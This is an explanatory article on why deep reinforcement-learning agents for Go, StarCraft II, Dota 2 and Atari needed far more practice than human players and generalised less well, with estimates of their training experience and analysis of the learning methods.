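# Why agents that mastered Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 learn more slowly than people and generalise less well

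## How an agent learns a game by trial and error

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Between 2016 and 2019, it produced programs that could match or beat top human players at three very hard games. In March 2016, AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, a result experts had expected to be at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). DeepMind's AlphaStar then placed above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

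These programs needed far more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime, and skill learned this way often fails to carry over when the map, the rules or the opponent changes. Calling an agent a slow learner could mean that it needs more experience, needs more time or ends up knowing less, and a program can do badly on one of these measures and very well on another.

### The three games

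In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Both see the whole board. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game. Stones never move once placed, so an early one can matter until the end, and nobody has found a good rule of thumb for scoring a half-finished position.

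StarCraft II has no turns. Each player picks one of three alien races, gathers resources, puts up buildings, trains units and sends them to fight, while the opponent does the same elsewhere on the map. A player sees only what their own units can see, and so has to send out scouts and remember what they found. The game ends when one side loses all its buildings or leaves. In a large collection of recorded games between good human players, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, found an average length of about 11 minutes, or 15,000 ticks of the game's internal clock. When they kept only the ticks at which the player did something, each game became 12 times shorter, which leaves roughly 1,250 decisions. Each decision has about 10<sup>26</sup> options, because one action combines a type of command, any subset of the player's units, a target and a delay before the next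 action. (Such counts depend heavily on what one treats as a single action. Plaat quotes estimates for StarCraft between 10<sup>50</sup> and 10<sup>200</sup>.)

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, collects gold to make it stronger, and works with teammates to destroy the main structure in the enemy base. As in StarCraft II, most of the map is hidden. A game runs for about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. It played a somewhat reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

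### The learning loop

Plaat describes reinforcement learning (RL) in terms of two parts, an agent and an environment, which here is the game. The agent observes the game's state, or as much of it as the rules allow, and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One such cycle is an environment step, the basic unit of experience. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, so learning means changing the network's weights until the policy earns more reward.

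The 2016 version of AlphaGo is about the cleanest example. Its makers first trained a network to imitate human experts and then improved it by play. The network takes in the board as a 19 × 19 image and outputs a probability for every legal move. The program draws a move according to those probabilities, the opponent replies, and the game goes on to its end. Every step before the last earns a reward of zero; the end of the game brings +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The weights then change by this rule:

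$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the network's weights, $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the move $a_t$ that it made in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is the final result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The update makes every move the program played a little more likely in the same position after a win, and a little less likely after a loss.

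A single game changes the network's probabilities only slightly. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, and the program happens to draw B and wins. With a step size of 0.01, applied to the raw scores behind the two probabilities, B rises from 40% to about 40.3%. A loss would have lowered it to about 39.7%. The win raises B's probability even if B was a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, so the updates separate good moves from bad only when averaged over many games.

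A network uses the same weights for every position, so each update also changes what the policy does on boards it has never met. If the policy were a table with one row per position, an update would affect only the positions the agent had played. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, too many for any program to learn one at a time, so deep RL is possible here only because the weights are shared. Sharing weights also produces the agent's generalisation, whether good or bad.

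An agent can receive rewards before the game ends. OpenAI's team gave its Dota agent extra reward for things like collecting resources, and found that this mattered for successful training.

Most game-playing agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a Go position from which the program wins nine games in ten has a value of +0.8. The program can use this estimate to judge a position without playing it out. During training, the estimate also serves as a baseline. A win from a position worth +0.8 is only 0.2 better than expected and should barely change the policy, while a win from a position worth −0.8 is 1.8 better than expected and should change it a lot. Researchers call this combination actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. OpenAI Five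 and AlphaStar trained with versions of it.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and put policy and value into one network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also gave that network more to learn from. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and this search usually produced better move probabilities than the network's own first output. Training then minimised

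$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted value $v$ towards the actual winner $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the search's probabilities $\pi$, so each position supplies a target for the move as well as for the result. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ small to discourage memorising.

All three programs got most or all of their opponents through self-play, which means training against current or past copies of oneself.

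### What "slow" can mean

When a learner practises a game, researchers can measure the experience it goes through (counted in games, hours of play or environment steps), the computation it uses, the calendar time that passes, and the level of play it reaches. A learner is more sample-efficient the less experience it needs to reach a stated level.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Three learners take up the same board game, which takes half an hour to play at human speed. The target is to win half their games against a club champion. Ana plays at the club in the evenings. Agent P runs on 1,000 machines at once, while Agent Q runs on a single machine and does more with each game.

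| Learner | Games to reach the target | Hours of play experienced | Machine-hours | Calendar days | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 200 | none | 300 | a little above the champion |
| Agent P | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 48,000 | 2 | beats everyone |
| Agent Q | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,400 | 100 | level with the champion |

Of the three, Agent P learns in the least calendar time and Ana in the most. The order reverses when learning is measured in games played, with P needing 5,000 times as many as Ana. Agent Q needs fewer games and less computation than P but takes fifty times as long. Anyone who cares about the final level would still choose P.

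Real projects also deliberately use more experience to shorten training. Berner and colleagues compared weight updates based on batches of about 123,000 environment steps with updates based on 983,000, eight times as many. Early in training, the larger batch reached a given rating in about 2.5 times fewer updates. With enough machines to supply the data, the agent gets there 2.5 times sooner but uses about 3.2 times as much experience. They suspected that the speed-up grows later in training. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. It played 4.9 million games in about three days, and after 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months.

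Even the calendar time it takes to train a Dota agent depends on what is counted. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because its developers kept changing the code and sometimes had to return to an earlier version. A second agent, trained from scratch on the finished setup, took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the original.

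The number of environment steps in a game depends on what the programmers count as a step. The same StarCraft II game has 15,000 steps if they count the game's ticks, or 1,250 if they count the player's actions. A Dota 2 game has 81,000 frames, but the agent makes only about 20,000 decisions for each of its five heroes. Games and hours of play are therefore safer units for comparing agents with people. The continuations an agent simulates during a search, such as AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 per move, should count as computation rather than extra games, just as a person's reading ahead does.

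On calendar time, then, these agents can be very quick. The case that they learn slowly rests on experience.

### Four grades of generalisation

Generalisation means keeping one's skill in situations that differ from those met in training. Researchers test it by changing something between training and testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the strict version, zero-shot testing, in which the agent gets no further training on the new situations. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the average reward on the training situations minus the average reward on unseen ones. In Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, the standard test is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then test it on the full range of levels.

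The gap can mislead on its own. An agent that acts at random does equally badly in training and test situations, so its gap is about zero. The gap is also zero when the test and training situations are the same.

When DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, the network memorised who won each game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The error on training positions rose slightly to 0.226, but the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

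Those were new positions in an unchanged game. For a whole agent, it helps to separate four larger kinds of change.

A new opponent seems the mildest change. The rules and the map stay the same, but the other side plays in a way that the agent did not meet in training. Kirk and colleagues leave new opponents and teammates out of their survey. They note that one could treat other players mathematically as part of the environment, but that the methods for handling new players differ a good deal from those for handling new environments.

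In a new layout, the rules stay the same but the map, level or starting position changes. Procgen tests agents on new layouts. Standard Go can hardly do so, because every game starts from the same empty grid. Mathieu and colleagues trained their StarCraft II agents on ten maps and evaluated them on the same ten, so their results do not measure performance on new maps either. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), which presents an agent that learns games by reasoning and planning, reports results on 32 layouts that the agent had not seen, separately from its results on other games.

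A change of rules goes further than a change of layout, because the same action now has a different effect. As a working test, only the layout has changed if a complete and correct description of the old game would still be true. In ten of the twenty text games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the visible situation changes from one attempt to the next while the hidden core rule stays the same. Some of the rules are deliberately perverse (in one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch), so that players cannot guess them from knowledge of ordinary games or workplaces. Commercial games often change their rules. OpenAI moved its agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with the world champions, but the agent kept training on the new version, so its win was not a zero-shot result. A new Dota hero is harder to classify. The old description stays true but is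 no longer complete, and since the agent has to find out what the new abilities do, adding a hero seems closer to a change of rules.

The last case is a wholly new game, with its own goal, pieces and actions. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In General Game Playing, a program must make decisions under formal rules it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in abstract turn-based environments without any instructions in words. A zero-shot score makes little sense in ARC-AGI-3, since nobody can play well before finding out the rules. Counting the steps the player needs is more sensible, and measuring generalisation this way is nearly the same as measuring sample efficiency.

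Success on a higher one of the four grades does not guarantee success on a lower one. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar scale, without the opponents, to language-model agents that revise their own notes, prompts and tools after each game. The revisions improved scores on unseen instances of the same difficulty in 16 of 18 pairings of method and game, but in 8 of the 18, scores fell on instances that the agent had already played. One agent that had practised only on a combat game improved more at a farming game than the same kind of agent that had practised on farming.

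## How much practice the agents and human players needed

AlphaGo trained on 160,000 human games and at least 100 million games of self-play before it beat Lee Sedol (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, 2016). AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games (Smithsonian Magazine, *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*). For the two video games, the developers measured practice in years of play at normal speed. Each StarCraft II agent had up to 200 years (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019), and OpenAI Five had about 45,000 years (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, Rerun, needed much less.

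| Agent | Practice | Training time | Human games used | Level reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 100 million games or more | several months | 160,000 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Lake and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games | 3 days | none | stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo | Smithsonian Magazine |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | yes, as a starting point | beat two professionals 5–0, with one race on one map | DeepMind |
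| AlphaStar, October 2019 | roughly 1,100 years per agent (estimate) | 44 days | 971,000 | above 99.8% of ranked players, with all three races | Vinyals and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 180 days over ten months | none | beat the world champions 2–0 | OpenAI |
| Rerun | roughly 7,000 years (estimate) | about two months | none | won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five | Berner and colleagues |

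### Go

Lake and colleagues compare AlphaGo's total with Lee's, writing that he had "probably played around 50,000 games in his entire life". By that estimate, AlphaGo's total was 2,000 times his.

The figure of 50,000 games is given without a source, but the true number can hardly be much higher. Playing that many in 25 years means five or six games a day, and a serious tournament game can take hours. Professionals also replay other people's games and work through set problems, which the figure doesn't include.

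AlphaGo trained in rounds of 30 million games. It had completed one round when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, in a match that DeepMind dates to October 2015. Before the match with Lee, DeepMind repeated the process several times against increasingly strong versions of the program, bringing the total to 100 million games.

AlphaGo's value network trained on only one position from each of 30 million games, so the number of games overstates its practice compared with that of a person, who can learn from every move. At 150 moves a game, 30 million positions would fill 200,000 complete games, only four times Lee's total. But that figure understates AlphaGo's practice, because positions from separate games are far more varied than successive positions from one game.

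AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner comparison because it used no human games and learned from positions throughout the games it played against itself. It played 4.9 million games, about 98 times Lee's 50,000. It ran on 4 specialised processors, compared with 48 for its predecessor. David Silver, who led the work, told reporters that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computation. The ratio in Go fell from about 2,000 to about 100 in a year and a half because of better training of the same kind of network, so any such ratio applies only to a particular training method at a particular date.

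### StarCraft II

The often-quoted 200 years is the amount of practice each agent had in the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019. DeepMind trained a league, a population of agents that learn by playing one another, for 14 days. The AlphaStar that faced the professionals was a mixture of the league's most effective agents, so its combined practice was more than 200 years.

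This version played only the Protoss race, only against Protoss, on one map. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a top professional who normally plays a different race, 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. The agent could see everything visible to its units across the whole map, whereas a person has to move a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, trained for seven days, lost an exhibition match to MaNa.

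Before their 200 years of practice, the agents learned to imitate recorded human games. Imitation alone produced a player that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind rated that player at around gold level, one of the lower leagues on the human ladder.

The October version, which reached Grandmaster level with all three races, practised for longer. Vinyals and colleagues report that the learning program behind each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each piece of data twice. A step covered 0.37 seconds of game time on average. Over 44 days this gives

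$$\frac{50{,}000}{2} \times 0.37 \times 44 \text{ days} \approx 407{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 1{,}100 \text{ years}$$

for each agent. Twelve agents trained side by side, so the whole league played for something like 13,000 years. The estimate assumes that the machines ran at full speed throughout and that the 50,000 includes the repeats. If it doesn't, the figures double.

AlphaStar first learned by imitating 971,000 human games. At about ten minutes each, these come to some 18 years of play, or 37 if both players' views count, and DeepMind divided them among three networks, one per race. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players, and about 1,100 more years of practice per agent raised it to above 99.8%. An agent that had to reach the 84% mark by trial and error would have needed more practice, perhaps a great deal more, so the 1,100 years understate what learning StarCraft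 II from scratch would take.

### Dota 2

OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but its developers used their own knowledge of Dota to design its reward and to script certain decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items.

OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice are 394 million hours. OpenAI does not give practice hours for the champions its agent beat, and DeepMind does not give them for TLO and MaNa, so the human figure here is an assumption. Valve released Dota 2 in 2013, about six years before the match. Someone who played ten hours a day, every day, for five and a half of those years would have reached 20,000 hours. On that assumption, OpenAI Five had about 20,000 times as much practice as a professional.

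Judging by the training log, the published figure of 45,000 years appears to be the team's playing time, not the sum of the five heroes' separate times. By April 2019, Berner and colleagues had run about 220,000 training iterations. Each iteration used 32 batches of between one and three million environment steps, and each step was 0.133 seconds of play for the whole team. That makes between 29,000 and 94,000 team-years, before any allowance for data that the agent used more than once. The published figure falls within that range, but it would be much too small if each hero's time were counted separately.

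The same arithmetic works better for Rerun, whose batch size stayed fixed. It ran for about 56,000 iterations:

$$56{,}000 \times 32 \times 983{,}040 \times 0.133 \text{ s} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{11} \text{ s} \approx 7{,}400 \text{ years}$$

Rerun trained on roughly 7,000 years of experience, allowing for slight reuse of some data. Compared with OpenAI Five, it used about 16% as much experience and 20% as much computation.

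| What counts | Years | Hours | Multiple of 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, team time | 45,000 | 394 million | 20,000 |
| OpenAI Five, each hero separately | 225,000 | 2.0 billion | 99,000 |
| Rerun, team time | 7,000 | 61 million | 3,100 |
| Rerun, each hero separately | 35,000 | 307 million | 15,000 |

Team time seems a better unit of practice than the summed time of the five heroes. A single network plays all five heroes and learns from all five, which is a reason to count them separately. But teammates in Dota share what they can see, so the five streams of observations are nearly identical, and the network learns less from them than it would from five different battles. And if the comparison is with the whole champion team, whose five members have 100,000 hours between them, counting individually multiplies both sides by five and leaves the ratio unchanged.

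Rerun is also the better guide to how much practice the method needs, because it had none of the first run's changes and reversals. But it had the advantage of starting with settings that OpenAI had learned from some of the first agent's 45,000 years of practice.

The conclusion hardly depends on the 20,000-hour figure. A person who had played nonstop since 2013 would have a little over 50,000 hours of practice, and Rerun would still have about 1,200 times as much.

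### Calendar time

The agents needed less calendar time than people do to master these three games. They trained for days or months, while Lee Sedol took decades to become the player whom AlphaGo beat.

The agents save time by playing many games at once. OpenAI Five played about 250 years of Dota per day of training, around 90,000 times real time. Berner and colleagues slowed each game to about half normal speed, because a machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. The same training would have taken 45,000 years with one copy of the game running at normal speed.

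So the advantage holds only in environments that someone can copy. OpenAI conceded that such amounts of experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", and named reducing the amount needed as a next challenge for the field. It also pointed to one way around the problem, a robotic hand that learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then turned a real one.

Whether agents learn faster than people in calendar time also depends on how long people take to learn the skill. A few weeks of training on thousands of machines looks quick for a skill that takes people years. But people can learn many simple video games in fifteen minutes, so in those games they can need less time than agents as well as less practice.

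### Practice beyond human level

Some of the agents' practice went into becoming better than any person, and it seems unfair to count that practice when the human total stops at human level. In the clearest example, AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor halfway through its three days of training, as Discover Magazine reports. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by then. Counting only those games halves the ratio to Lee's total from 98 to 49.

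Rerun's last improvements took the most practice. Its developers rated it on a scale where a gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games. It reached 210 points after about 2,000 years of play, and then needed some 5,000 more to reach 258. Early points take less practice partly because it is easy to learn to beat bad players every time. But even the first 2,000 years amount to 17 million hours, nearly 900 times the professional's 20,000, and at that stage Rerun would still have lost to its finished version almost every time.

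OpenAI Five's first run gave it about 10,000 years of practice, but it still lost to far less experienced professionals at The International, Dota's world championship, in 2018. Counting only the practice needed to reach human level might reduce the ratio of agent to human practice by a factor of two, or even ten, but that ratio is in the thousands.

*GDI* (2021) makes a similar comparison for games on the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. People have set world records within a few years or even months, while Agent57, a DeepMind agent built to beat the human benchmark on these games, needed decades of play to get similar results. The record holders weren't playing all of that time, so the gap in hours of play must be wider than the gap in years.

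### People and agents at the same score

Atari games are a fairer test, because a person can become good at one in a single session. Researchers can therefore compare people and agents at the same score, well below any world record.

DeepMind's 2015 agent, DQN (deep Q-network), learned to play 49 of these games from the screen image and the score. It learned each game from scratch, playing for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours. It was compared with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, and it reached human level on 29 of the games.

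Lake and colleagues chose one of DQN's failures, Frostbite, in which the player hops across drifting ice floes to build an igloo. After its 924 hours, DQN had less than 10% of the tester's score. An improved version reached 83%, but it learned gradually, scoring under 3.5% after two hours (random play gets about 1.5%), 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

Two of the paper's authors then watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised the game themselves. One scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes and the other 6,710 after at most 20. Both beat the tester's average of 4,335 with about 1/2,800 of the agent's practice. This was an informal trial with only two players, who had good reason to want people to do well, and scores vary a lot from game to game.

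In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues compared people with an agent more systematically. They chose two games in which people outscore the fully trained agent, Frostbite and Venture, and two in which the agent outscores people, Amidar and Stargunner. They recruited players online and gave each a game they had never played: 71 people got Frostbite, 18 Venture, 19 Amidar and 19 Stargunner. The researchers told players only that the arrow keys and the space bar worked, and asked them to try to figure out the rest. Players had to play for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores. The agent, a stronger descendant of DQN, was measured after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play.

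People did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the scores the agent had reached after 46 and 115 hours of practice. In three of the four, they reached the professional tester's score within their 15 minutes of play, and in Amidar they had made good progress towards it. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score the agent had reached after 920 hours.

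If "a few minutes" means five, the agent needed about 550 times as much play to reach its 46-hour score and about 1,400 times as much to reach its 115-hour score. These multiples are rough. The human curves plot each player's best score so far, so a lucky game can raise a curve permanently, and the curves somewhat overstate how well people played. Correcting for luck might reduce a factor of 1,000 to a few hundred, but the agent would still have needed more play than people did.

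A learner can need hundreds of times more experience and still finish with the higher score, as the agent did in Amidar and Stargunner. Slow learning alone is therefore not evidence that the agent ends up knowing less.

### Years of life, and evolution before that

Tsividis and colleagues call part of their comparison unfair, because people come to the game with a working visual system, whereas the agent has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how quickly people and the agent improved from equal scores, including scores at which the agent was already playing fairly well. The agent took another 69 hours to get from its score at 46 hours to its score at 115 hours, while people passed both scores within minutes. After 46 hours the agent could presumably make out the screen reasonably well, so learning to see probably does not explain most of the next 69 hours.

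A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper made a broader form of the objection, arguing that a person and DQN are not attempting the same task because the person has already met a long series of related problems, while DQN is meeting its first. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that people "never start completely from scratch" and that this explains their success.

How much the objection matters depends on the game. A 25-year-old has lived for about 219,000 hours, including sleep. That is more than 200 times the 924 hours DQN spent on Frostbite, so if all of life counts as practice, the person is by far the more experienced player. For Dota 2 the objection fails, because even if every hour of those 25 years had been Dota practice, Rerun would still have had 280 times as much, and OpenAI Five 1,800 times as much. AlphaGo Zero and the first AlphaStar lie in between. At an hour a game,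 AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take 560 years, which is 22 times as long as the 25-year-old has lived, and AlphaStar's 200 years of play are eight times as long.

Lake and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a program called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by copying expert networks, spending about 18.5 hours on each. It then needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that would have taken four or five million without this training. Even a million frames is more than four and a half hours of play, and Lake and colleagues had the impression that people reach those scores in a few minutes. However, people also learn much more during childhood than Actor-Mimic could learn from 13 games.

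If evolution has left the human brain with the results of millions of years of trial and error by whole populations, then people have had far more training than even 45,000 years of Dota. Nobody can put a sensible number on that training, because it is unclear how much an ancestor's life should count as practice for Go.

Life experience and evolution may well explain why people need so little practice, but they don't change the measured difference in practice time. A person can draw on them for every game, while DQN had to train for 924 hours on each new one. Over 49 games, that came to about 45,000 hours, compared with roughly 98 for the human tester.

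In 2016 Lake and colleagues doubted that an agent could acquire through training the kind of starting knowledge that people inherit. They thought that adjusting the weights of a fixed network might never produce it, however much data the network received, and that training might also have to change the network's structure, as evolution changed the brain's. They agreed that much larger training sets and richer tasks were worth trying. Models pretrained on huge collections of text are the fullest attempt so far, and their pretraining data should count as experience, just as a person's childhood does.

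## How little an agent learns from each game

The agents' need for so much practice begins with the rule that changes their weights. AlphaGo made every move of a won game slightly more probable and every move of a lost game slightly less so. OpenAI Five learned with a refinement of the same idea, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers still use widely. Its core is the policy-gradient update:

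$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action that the agent took, as in AlphaGo's rule. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The logarithm makes the update larger for improbable actions, which compensates for how rarely the agent tries them. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, replaces AlphaGo's +1 or −1 with the reward that followed the action minus the reward the value function had predicted. The update averages over the $N$ decisions in a batch (983,040 in OpenAI's Rerun), and the learning rate $\alpha$, which started at 0.00005 in Rerun, keeps the step small.

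### One result for 20,000 decisions

This formula doesn't identify which decisions won the game. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called credit assignment, and the policy gradient handles it by averaging over many games.

A toy model shows how many games it can take to learn whether one decision was good when the only reward is for winning. Suppose a side makes $N$ decisions in a game, each equally likely to be good or bad, and wins if more than half are good. With 20,000 decisions, a side wins 50.3% of its games if it gets one particular decision right and 49.7% if it gets it wrong. To detect that difference at two standard errors, a learner needs about $2\pi N$ games, or 126,000. At 45 minutes each, they would take almost eleven years of nonstop play. With 150 decisions, about as many as there are moves in a game of Go, the win rates are 53.3% and 46.7%, and 940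 games are enough.

Real games are easier to learn from than this in some ways. A few decisions matter far more than the rest, the same games provide evidence about all 20,000 decisions at once, and a network applies what it learns to similar situations. A good value function also helps, because its estimate can drop as soon as a mistake makes the position worse. But the value function has to learn from the same uninformative results, and the policy keeps changing while the agent gathers evidence.

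### Rewards before the end

OpenAI dealt with this by rewarding the agent for things that Dota players generally agree are good. Berner and colleagues list the weights. Winning earns each hero 5 points and destroying a barracks earns 6, while a hero loses 1 for dying. Each unit of gold earns 0.006, so early in the game 833 gold is worth about as much to a hero as winning. The weights of everything except the win shrink by 40% every ten minutes. Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6, because the kill already brings in so much gold and experience that the total reward would otherwise be too high.

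The team also had to decide how far ahead the agent should look. Most RL agents discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and if each step lasts $T$ seconds, the agent's horizon is

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.133 \text{ s}}{1 - 0.9993} = 190 \text{ s}$$

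OpenAI gives the horizon as 180 seconds; the difference comes from rounding $\gamma$. A reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward six minutes away for 14%. A win 45 minutes away counts for about three ten-millionths, so it affects the opening moves less than a single unit of gold does. The prospect of winning therefore had very little direct influence on the agent's opening play. The agent learned to gain gold and experience and destroy towers over the next few minutes, and the designers supplied the knowledge that these things lead to victory.

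A longer horizon includes more of an action's consequences, but also more events the action didn't affect. An already skilled agent won more games when the team continued training it with longer horizons. The gains diminished but continued up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They take this as evidence that the method can assign credit over thousands of steps. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn with such a long horizon from the start, because the value function was already good when the team lengthened the horizon.

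In a smaller experiment, OpenAI removed all the intermediate rewards and set the horizon to an hour. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 105 and the finished Rerun 258. But it needed much more experience than the agent trained with intermediate rewards. It also played the beginning of the game worse than the end, as one would expect if credit fades with distance from the result.

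Credit also has to go to the right teammate. If all five heroes share every reward, each hero's signal contains the noise of four others; if none of them share, nobody has a reason to help. OpenAI used a blend,

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is a setting the developers called "team spirit". Selfish heroes ($\tau = 0$) learned fastest at the very start, and a value of 0.5 soon overtook them. Rerun began at 0.3 and moved to 0.8.

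The drawback of shaped rewards is that the agent maximises the points rather than its chance of winning. While debugging, a member of the team found that with 128 of the network's learned parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The developers think that training had missed this improvement because the change left the shaped reward about the same.

### Why agents discard their games

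The policy gradient is an average over what the *current* policy does. An advantage measures how well an action turned out given what the agent did afterwards, which would be different after a few updates. For example, charging at an enemy is a mistake if teammates don't follow, but a good move once they have learned to. Training on an old record of a failed charge can then discourage the agent from charging when it would now work. This is why on-policy methods discard games almost as soon as they have learned from them.

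PPO compares the probability of each recorded action under the new policy with its probability when the agent acted, and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit, which OpenAI set at 20%. If the agent chose an action with probability 40% and the action turned out well, PPO rewards increasing that probability only up to 48%.

OpenAI tested how much this discarding matters. It ran agents for about a week at one eighth of Rerun's scale, changed one setting at a time, and counted how many updates each agent needed to reach fixed ratings. To make the agents reuse data, it cut the number of machines playing the game by a factor of 2, 4 or 8 without changing the number that do the learning. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With one eighth of the game-playing machines, the agent used each sample a measured 6.3 times on average and never reached a rating of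 75, which left it worse than the hand-written program.

However, this speed is measured per update, and an agent that uses each sample twice needs only half as much new play for each update. If it also needs twice as many updates, its total experience is the same. With three uses per sample and the same doubling of updates, it needs about a third less. So moderate reuse mostly wasted computation, while heavy reuse ruined the agent. Some of the damage may come from less varied data rather than from repetition, because raising reuse by cutting the number of machines also reduced the number of games in progress. The best result came from doubling the number of machines, which left many samples unused. Berner and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such low reuse "underlines how sample inefficient" their algorithms are.

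Old data harmed training even when the agent used it only once. At first, the machines sent data to the learner only after finishing a whole game. By then the data could be hours old and the learner could have updated the weights thousands of times, so the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In a controlled test, the team held data back in a queue and found that a delay of about eight versions of the policy, or a few minutes, slowed learning badly. In the final system, the machines sent data after about every half minute of play.

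These were short runs early in training, in one game and with one algorithm, PPO. OpenAI considered several others without comparing them carefully, and settled on PPO because it was the first to show any progress.

### Rewards the agent never finds

An update can make an action more probable only if the agent has tried it. In Dota 2, a neutral monster called Roshan stays in a fixed place on the map. Killing him yields the Aegis, an item that brings a hero back to life, and OpenAI gave the agent 5 points for picking it up, the same as for winning. But early in training the heroes were far too weak to kill Roshan, so the agent learned to stay away. Later the heroes were strong enough, but the agent no longer went near him, so it couldn't find out that they could now kill him.

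To solve this, the developers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, from zero to the full value. In some games even a bad team could kill him, so the agent could learn that killing him was worthwhile and work up to fighting the monster at full strength. This solution relied on people who already knew that Roshan was worth killing.

The team also gave the agent a small bonus for varying its choices. If the bonus was too small, exploration was harder, and if it was too large, the actions were too random. Random variation finds things that are one or two actions away, but it is almost useless for finding a plan that needs five heroes to walk across the map and fight together for some time.

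### Small steps and weak assumptions

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter et al., 2019) traces the slowness of deep RL to two causes. One is that the network learns by making small adjustments to its weights. The adjustments have to be small because large ones would fit the network to the latest few games, including their chance outcomes, and overwrite what the same weights had learned about other situations.

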